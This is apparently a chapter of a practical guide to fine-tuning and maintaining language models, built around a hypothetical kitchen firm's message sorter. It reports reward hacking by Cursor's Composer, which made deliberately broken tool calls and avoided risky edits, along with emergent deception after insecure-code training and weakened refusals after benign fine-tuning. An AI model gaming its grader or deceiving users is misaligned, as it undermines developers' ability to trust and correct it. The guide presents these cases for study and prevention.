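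The coding loss came mostly from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The score fell from 54.0 to 48.3, a difference of about five tasks, which could easily be chance. But the smaller version of Thomson also dropped on this test, from 45.2 to 40.5, and the two drops together make a real loss more likely than either does alone.

The large model's Terminal-Bench score had already fallen to 47.7 after the first stage of training, which changed how the model answered political questions and used a tiny fraction of the computing. The legal training that followed did little further harm to the score. A firm that tests only the finished model can't tell which stage to fix.

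The factuality loss may matter more to lawyers. The factuality score combines a test of short factual questions with a test of whether a model stays faithful to the documents it receives. Scores barely changed on the factual questions or on cases where the documents contradict one another, so the loss probably came from the remaining cases, where the documents don't contain the answer and the model should say so.

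### Overconfidence after domain training

Training a model on a subject doesn't necessarily improve every skill in that subject. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1% at choosing the right definition of a term in a patient's notes from five options, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

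The other task was to decide whether a word in the notes was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The medical model was wrong on 368 words that the general model got right, and right on 197 that the general model got wrong. In 367 of those 368, the medical model mistook an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", for jargon.

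The medical model was also more confident when it was wrong. On the words that only one of the two models got wrong, the average gap between the scores for the two possible answers corresponds to about 95% confidence for the medical model and 84% for the general one.

Keng and Sun traced the errors to a few components that both models share. Medical training seems to have amplified the ones that favour the answer "jargon". Adjusting how much each component contributed raised the medical model's accuracy to 56.1%. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and it can't separate the effects of medical training in general from those of flaws in UltraMedical's data or method. They tried to train their own version as a control but couldn't make one good enough to use.

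Overconfidence matters when software acts on a model's scores. Suppose the kitchen firm sends a message to a clerk whenever the trained model is less than 70% sure of its category. If the model is overconfident, too few messages will reach the clerk and more misclassified ones will go to the wrong teams. The firm should therefore check the scores against labelled messages before relying on them.

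### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that further fine-tuning could weaken those refusals even when the new data was harmless. They suggested forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on harmless data, producing 138 versions (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

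The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of training data. General instructions paired with helpful answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 adapter runs on the seven main models. Data for a single task, either school maths or medical exam questions, mostly left refusals within a few points of where they started. The exception was one model whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after maths training. General instruction data likely weakens refusals because it contains answers to every kind of request and no refusals.

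*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that the same school maths data did substantial damage to Llama 3.1 8B, which kept refusing harmful requests in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Differences in the training settings or the safety tests may explain the disagreement. Either way, a firm can't assume that training on a narrow task is safe.

To find out what had changed, Cao and colleagues fitted simple classifiers on the original models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the trained models. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared just before the answer began, where the classifiers' original cut-off typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

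The models could therefore still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, which is evidence against forgetting as the cause. The link between that distinction and refusal had weakened. A repair may not need to reteach the models what is harmful, though the study didn't test one.

A sorting model has little opportunity to help with anything harmful if ordinary software rejects any output other than one of its 40 category names. A model that drafts replies is riskier because a firm's past replies resemble general instruction data, with thousands of examples of staff helping and few of staff refusing.

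### Bad behaviour can spread

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can have wider effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code. The effect didn't appear when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on security. The intentions the examples implied for the assistant seem to have mattered more than the faulty code.

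*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) adds that later training on harmless data can erase a behaviour learned in earlier training, even when the model's abilities stay intact. The erased behaviour could be an unwanted trait or a wanted one, such as a trained habit of asking for the order number.

The risk for the kitchen firm is that some past replies in its archive may contain excuses that a clerk knew were false, for instance that a refund was "with the bank" when nobody had sent it. It's uncertain whether a few such replies would make a model dishonest elsewhere, but deleting them takes little effort.

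### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

If the grader in reinforcement learning gives a good score to something the firm doesn't want, training will produce more of it.

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two exploits that the model learned. The first involved tool calls, which Composer makes to do things such as read a file. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples were never penalised.

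Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task that the model completes 20% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call scores 0, so training favours broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the score came from the edits the model made, so the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Each question looked reasonable by itself, but the share of requests that led to an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed because it tracked that share separately, and it changed the scoring.

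Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch because they complain when their work isn't done. That is true only to the extent that the score reflects what users want, and both exploits arose where it didn't. If the kitchen firm trained its sorting model to minimise forwarded messages, the model might learn to overuse a category whose team never forwards anything. The firm should therefore also track how often the model chooses each category.

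Developers can close some loopholes in the grader before training. If a model is rewarded for the share of its claims that the documents support, it can score well by making one safe claim. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for the number of supported claims, with each extra claim worth less than the last. That could encourage padding, so a judge also checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. In drafting tasks, an answer that isn't the requested type of document scores zero, however well written.

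### Testing before and after training

Retention tests measure abilities outside the target task, on the base model and on each trained version. They should cover the abilities the firm will still use. The kitchen firm's sorting model never has to write code, so losing that ability does no harm, but it must still handle misspellings, other languages and messages that contain two complaints.

A retention test needs fewer cases than a comparison of two close competitors. By Kotawala's formula, about 300 cases will usually reveal a five-point drop if the two versions differ on 10% of them. The firm should decide how large a drop it will accept before training, because a gain on the main task can make a large loss look acceptable afterwards.

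Chen and colleagues ran 10% to 15% of the examples from public tests throughout training and compared each version with the base model. They kept other tests for the end. The coding tests they monitored were mostly short programming exercises and tool calls, which may explain why they missed the decline on long terminal tasks. Tests used during training need to resemble the work the model will do.

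Some of the abilities to check are behavioural. Cursor tests whether its model understands ambiguous requests, avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question, and handles interruptions. A firm that uses a model to draft replies to customers could test whether the model stays polite when a customer is abusive.

Refusal tests need both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar, because a model that refuses everything is useless. For the kitchen firm, a harmful request might be a customer asking for another customer's address, while a harmless one might be a customer asking how to change the delivery address on their own order. Cao and colleagues used 288 requests of each kind and had two models sort the answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and nonsense. The original models already complied with between 0.7% and 24.3% of harmful requests, so the test is also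 useful for choosing a base model.

The firm has to test the exact version it will use. When Cao and colleagues repeated a training run, changing only the random choices, compliance with harmful requests typically varied by 5 points, and in one case by 26. Monthly retraining on nearly identical data could therefore produce a noticeably less safe model.

To test honesty, the firm can give the model 300 refund questions with the order record missing and count the drafts that still state a date. A correct draft says that someone will check. The firm should also run the same questions on the base model, which may already invent dates.

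People should also read a sample of ordinary outputs, because a test finds only the faults somebody expected. Small samples can't rule out rare faults, though. If a clerk reads 100 drafts and finds no false promise, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Reducing the damage

The easiest protection is to use the trained model only for its task. The kitchen firm can sort messages with a small trained model and draft replies with a general one, so customers aren't affected if training makes the sorting model worse at conversation.

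If one model has to handle both the specialised task and general requests, the firm can mix general data into the training set. *Shared SFT Lessons* reports that harmless answers written by the model itself preserve its abilities, while answers written by another model can damage them. So the firm would collect ordinary requests, record the base model's answers before training and add those pairs to its task examples. The model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so they contain few of the unlikely tokens that change its weights most.

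The same reasoning may explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, tends to preserve general ability. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on several tasks, one after another, lowered a model's score on a broad knowledge exam from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the tasks together still lowered the score by 14.3 points. Reinforcement learning on the tasks preserved general ability and slightly improved the model's score on one test of whether it describes things that aren't there.

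Changing fewer weights can preserve more of a model's refusals. Training on general instruction data raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with adapters, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning. A model trained with an adapter therefore still needs a refusal test. Methods that protect refusals directly can reduce accuracy on other tasks. In a harsher experiment with harmful training data, a model trained with *RefusalGuard* got 63.5% of maths problems right, against 72.5% with an ordinary adapter.

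Another option is to change how much each token counts in training. Heimann and Jacob found that the relative weight of the answers and the surrounding text also controls how far safety erodes, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

A firm can also correct the trained model's output without changing the model. Tang and colleagues have the trained model answer first, then give the base model that answer, the original question and an instruction to rely on the answer unless it contains a concrete error. Across the 19 pairs, this kept 92% of the gain from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general ability. The nutrition system again recognised non-food messages 98% of the time. The method also works when a stronger general model replaces the base model. When Gemini 3.5 Flash received a small trained model's answers, its average error on nutrition estimates fell from 17.4 to 14.1, lower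 than either model's error alone.

The drawback is that every request now needs two models. The kitchen firm could limit the cost by sending the general model only the messages the trained one is unsure about, provided it has checked that the trained model's confidence scores are reliable.

### A limited release

Even a model that passes every test should start with a small share of the traffic. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor runs its test sets on each new version to look for regressions and has also compared versions on live users. In one comparison, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A test of a few hundred cases could not reliably detect differences that small.

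The kitchen firm could first run the new model on live messages without acting on its answers, and have a clerk read a sample of the messages on which it disagrees with the current system. It could then let the new model sort 5% of messages, about 3,300 a day. If the receiving teams reliably forward misplaced messages, the firm could estimate the new error rate to within about one percentage point from a single day's messages. It should keep the old system available so that it can switch back the same afternoon.

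## Keeping a trained model in service

Once the kitchen firm's new model handles all the traffic, its weights stay the same, but customers start writing about products that did not exist when the clerks labelled the training messages. The firm also revises its policies, better base models come out, and a company that hosts the model may withdraw it.

### When messages and labels change

Suppose the firm starts selling air fryers, which soon account for 6% of messages, and the model gets 40% of those wrong because nothing in its training data resembled them. The overall error rate rises from 10% to

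0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 40% = 11.8%.

A monthly check on 500 random messages has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so it could easily miss the rise. But about 30 of the 500 will concern air fryers, and if the model gets 12 of those wrong when three would be normal, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. The firm should therefore also break its errors down by product and language. If it checks dozens of groups, one will look bad by chance, so it should label another 100 messages from a suspicious group before acting.

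Two clerks can label 500 messages a month for $250 at the firm's rates. The firm can also have them label messages that a team forwarded or that the model labelled with low confidence. These make better training examples, but including them in the random sample would inflate the measured error rate.

Some warning signs need no labels, such as a jump in the share of messages that teams forward or that the model is unsure about. A jump in messages assigned to one category could mean a faulty batch of kettles or a failing model, and someone has to read a few messages to find out which.

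Labels also go out of date, including those in the test set. If a shorter refund promise changes the right answer for 3% of test messages, a model that has correctly learned the new rule will score three percentage points lower on the old test. The firm should store a date and a version of the category definitions with every label, so that it can find the labels a new rule affects.

### How OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

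A firm that trains a model through a host also depends on the host's plans. OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages:

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Training for organisations that had never used the service |
| 2 July 2026 | Training for organisations that had not run a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
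| 6 January 2027 | Training for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their tuned versions |

In May OpenAI told customers that their tuned models would keep running until it retired the base models. It announced the January retirements on 14 October, giving customers three months' notice. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period in its announcement, and that customers have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it.

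The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model. It costs less per token than the retired models, but it reasons before answering by default, which can slow responses and raise the total cost. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning.

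Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, said much the same on LinkedIn. He thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, thinks a few companies such as Cursor are training more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a general model. Arize has a commercial interest in that second group, as does Tessl, which published Sawers' article.

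Customers were less convinced. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini was wasted, and pointed out that OpenAI had offered only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. The thread also included complaints about rising prices and a suspicion that OpenAI is short of GPUs. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user said that a tuned GPT-4.1 could give a fictional character a consistent personality, which prompting and retrieval could not.

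OpenAI's explanation is plausible for tasks where the difficulty lies in following instructions. In Airbnb's test, a long prompt made the commercial general models roughly as accurate as the trained classifier. But a long prompt does not help a firm that trains a small model for speed, as Airbnb did. Demand for OpenAI's tuning service is a poor measure of demand for training, because by May 2026 the newest models it could tune were a year old.

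*Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, from Lorica's newsletter Gradient Flow, takes the opposite view of the market. It argues that it keeps getting easier to go from having some data to owning a model that fits it.

### Who still offers training

In December 2026 a firm can still pay several large companies to train a model:

| Company | Models customers can train | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash; open-weight Gemma 4 models | Google runs the tuned Gemini models and may charge more for them than for the originals |
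| Amazon | Ergo, Nova, Gemma, Nemotron, Qwen | Custom models stay in the customer's own cloud account |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | Existing customers only |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, including its own Inkling family | Customers pay by the token and can download the trained weights |

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. It made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers can continue training a model they have already tuned, and reinforcement learning is available as a preview.

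Google bills by use, so a small firm could avoid renting GPUs that sit idle. But Google's December 2025 documentation excludes fine-tuning from its service-level agreements, which promise a certain level of availability. Customers have also faced losing a tuned model before they could tune a newer one. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer describes running a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026, although no newer Gemini model could be tuned. Gemini 3 tuning first became generally available four months after that date, and only for the smaller Flash models.

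Amazon offers the widest choice of methods, including supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, according to AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*. Its Nova Forge programme also lets customers start from partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models and mix their own data with Amazon's, which is meant to limit forgetting. SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025) reported a launch price of $100,000 a year, more than the kitchen firm's whole build budget. Amazon promises that every custom model "stays yours", but a firm should ask whether it could run a tuned Nova model outside Amazon's cloud.

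Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and retires them on its own schedule. In June 2026 it listed October 2027 as the end date for tuned GPT-4.1 models, nine months after OpenAI switches off its own. Existing customers could keep training until at least April 2027. Microsoft has moved such dates before. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post by a Microsoft employee (davevoutila, 2026), gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for tuned GPT-4o models, and by June the date was 1 October.

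Thinking Machines sells model training through a service called Tinker. Customers can download what they train and run it elsewhere, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*. Tinker drops older base models, though Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* says the company aims to give notice and suggest a replacement. Fireworks offers both training and hosting for open-weight models, and Cursor used it for Composer 2.

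### Depending on a host or on a base model

A host can end access for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. After SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor with models, and on 28 August 2026 it proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to doubt that SpaceX would follow the terms of service, and describes the 11 weeks' notice as the longest the contract provided for. Cursor still had its own Composer models, which are built on an open-weight model.

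Nobody can withdraw weights that a firm has already downloaded, but hosts do stop serving models. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, and the hosting company Doubleword shut down its copy on 30 October, according to Doubleword's *Inkling*. Anyone who had tuned Inkling and kept the files could move to another host. Running it without a host would be hard, because the full-precision weights take up 2 terabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. The kitchen firm could run its own model much more easily, since a model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes. If the firm trains a LoRA adapter, it must also save the exact base model, because the adapter is useless without it.

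A firm that owns its model's weights also has to maintain the model. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a tuned model to a fork, a private copy of someone else's software that its owner has to update whenever the original changes. The firm can ignore a new base model for a while, but its own model will fall behind. The next base model may also not be free. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Alibaba, which makes Qwen, wants to charge its biggest users.

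Thomson Reuters limits this risk by treating its base model as replaceable. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, said that nothing "necessarily ties us to Qwen". Later versions may start from an Inkling model instead, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*. C3 AI has repeated its training on five generations of open models. Both companies keep their data, tests and training methods when they replace the weights.

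### Chinese base models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models. It put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb and Cursor's maker (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*), and in July to DoorDash. The letter to Airbnb, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cites Chinese laws that require companies to assist the security services, and research linking security flaws in code written by DeepSeek's model to politically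 sensitive prompts. The chairs accept that Chinese models offer competitive abilities, lower costs and greater scope for customisation (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*).

In a report of 20 November, two House committee chairs call the spread of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. These recommendations are not law, but a firm that sells to the US government should plan for them.

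The security risk depends on what the model does. If the kitchen firm runs a Qwen model on its own server, no messages go to Alibaba. Ordinary software rejects any output that isn't one of the 40 category names, so a hidden flaw could make the model misfile some messages but do little more. A coding agent with access to a company's systems could do far more damage, because a flaw in the code it writes might go unnoticed for years.

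A model's nationality is not always clear either. Inkling is American, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that its final training phase used data generated by open models including Kimi K2.5.

Some companies have been slow to name the base model behind their products. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, users learned from outside reports that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, Kimi's maker, congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That settled whether Cursor had permission, but not whether it should have told its customers at launch. Cursor's technical report does name Kimi. Thomson Reuters' launch announcement mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation", and Hron identified the model as Qwen in an interview.

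The kitchen firm should tell business customers which base it uses if they ask. It should also train its model on an American or European base, such as Gemma, and compare the two on the same test. If the Chinese base is half a point more accurate, the extra accuracy is worth $2,500 a month at two million messages, and the firm can weigh that against the risk of having to replace the base in a hurry.

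### A maintenance routine

The firm can keep the model under control with a short list of regular jobs:

1. Every month, label 500 random messages and run them through both the trained model and the best affordable general model.
2. At each major release of a general model, tune the prompt for it and repeat the comparison on a larger test set. Reusing the old prompt could make the new model look worse than it is, as Yu and colleagues' results suggest. Large price cuts are another reason to repeat it. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).
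3. Keep the messages, labels, category definitions, test sets, prompts and training settings in ordinary files outside any host's system, along with the base model's weights and licence.
4. Once or twice a year, train a newer base model on the full, corrected data and compare it with the model in service.
5. Switch the trained model off when its lead falls below a limit that the firm has set in advance.

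Retraining should cost much less than the first build, because the labels, tests and code already exist. If retraining takes $10,000 of an engineer's time and the newer base model lowers the error rate by one percentage point, it pays for itself in two months.

Switching off the trained model saves money once its lead over Haiku 5.5 falls below about 1.4 percentage points. At two million messages a month, the trained model costs $7,500 in servers and upkeep, while Haiku 5.5 would cost $400. To cover the $7,100 difference at $0.25 per error, the trained model has to make 28,400 fewer errors a month.

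One month's sample is too small to measure such a lead. Six months of samples contain 3,000 messages, which would give a margin of about 1.6 points either way if exactly one of the two models is right on 19% of them. The firm might decide to switch off the trained model when its lead over the last six months is below 1.4 points at two comparisons in a row. It should write this rule down before launch, because the people who built the model will find reasons to keep it running for another quarter.

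Any replacement should handle only a small share of live messages at first, as the first model did. Microsoft's guidance on moving between model generations, as news.baeke.info (2026) summarises it, also recommends this. In its worked example, the developer ends up deliberately splitting the traffic between two models.

### Splitting traffic between models

Thomson Reuters does this too. Its Thomson model handles about 5% to 10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers, according to Lorica. Thomson mainly reads large collections of documents, such as the contracts a buyer must check before taking over a company. CoCounsel uses Claude, OpenAI's models, Gemini and smaller models for the rest. SiliconANGLE reports that Thomson is the default for the document-review feature, but administrators can choose another model.

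This arrangement suits a model with high fixed costs because the model is used where volume is large and the task hardly varies. A small share of the traffic may be enough to cover those costs if it includes millions of similar requests.

The kitchen firm has only one task, so it could split messages by difficulty instead. Suppose it sends Claude Fable 5.2 the 10% of messages on which the trained model has the lowest confidence scores, or 200,000 a month. With the fixed text cached, that costs about $900. If the trained model would get 40% of them wrong and Fable 25%, the firm avoids 30,000 errors, which saves $7,500, and its overall error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. These figures are invented, and the saving disappears if Fable gets just as many of those messages wrong. The firm can check that on its development set before it sends any live traffic to Fable.

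Using a general model every day also gives the firm a tested fallback. If a host withdraws the trained model at three months' notice, or a new base model turns out worse than the old one, the firm can send more messages to the general model while it retrains.
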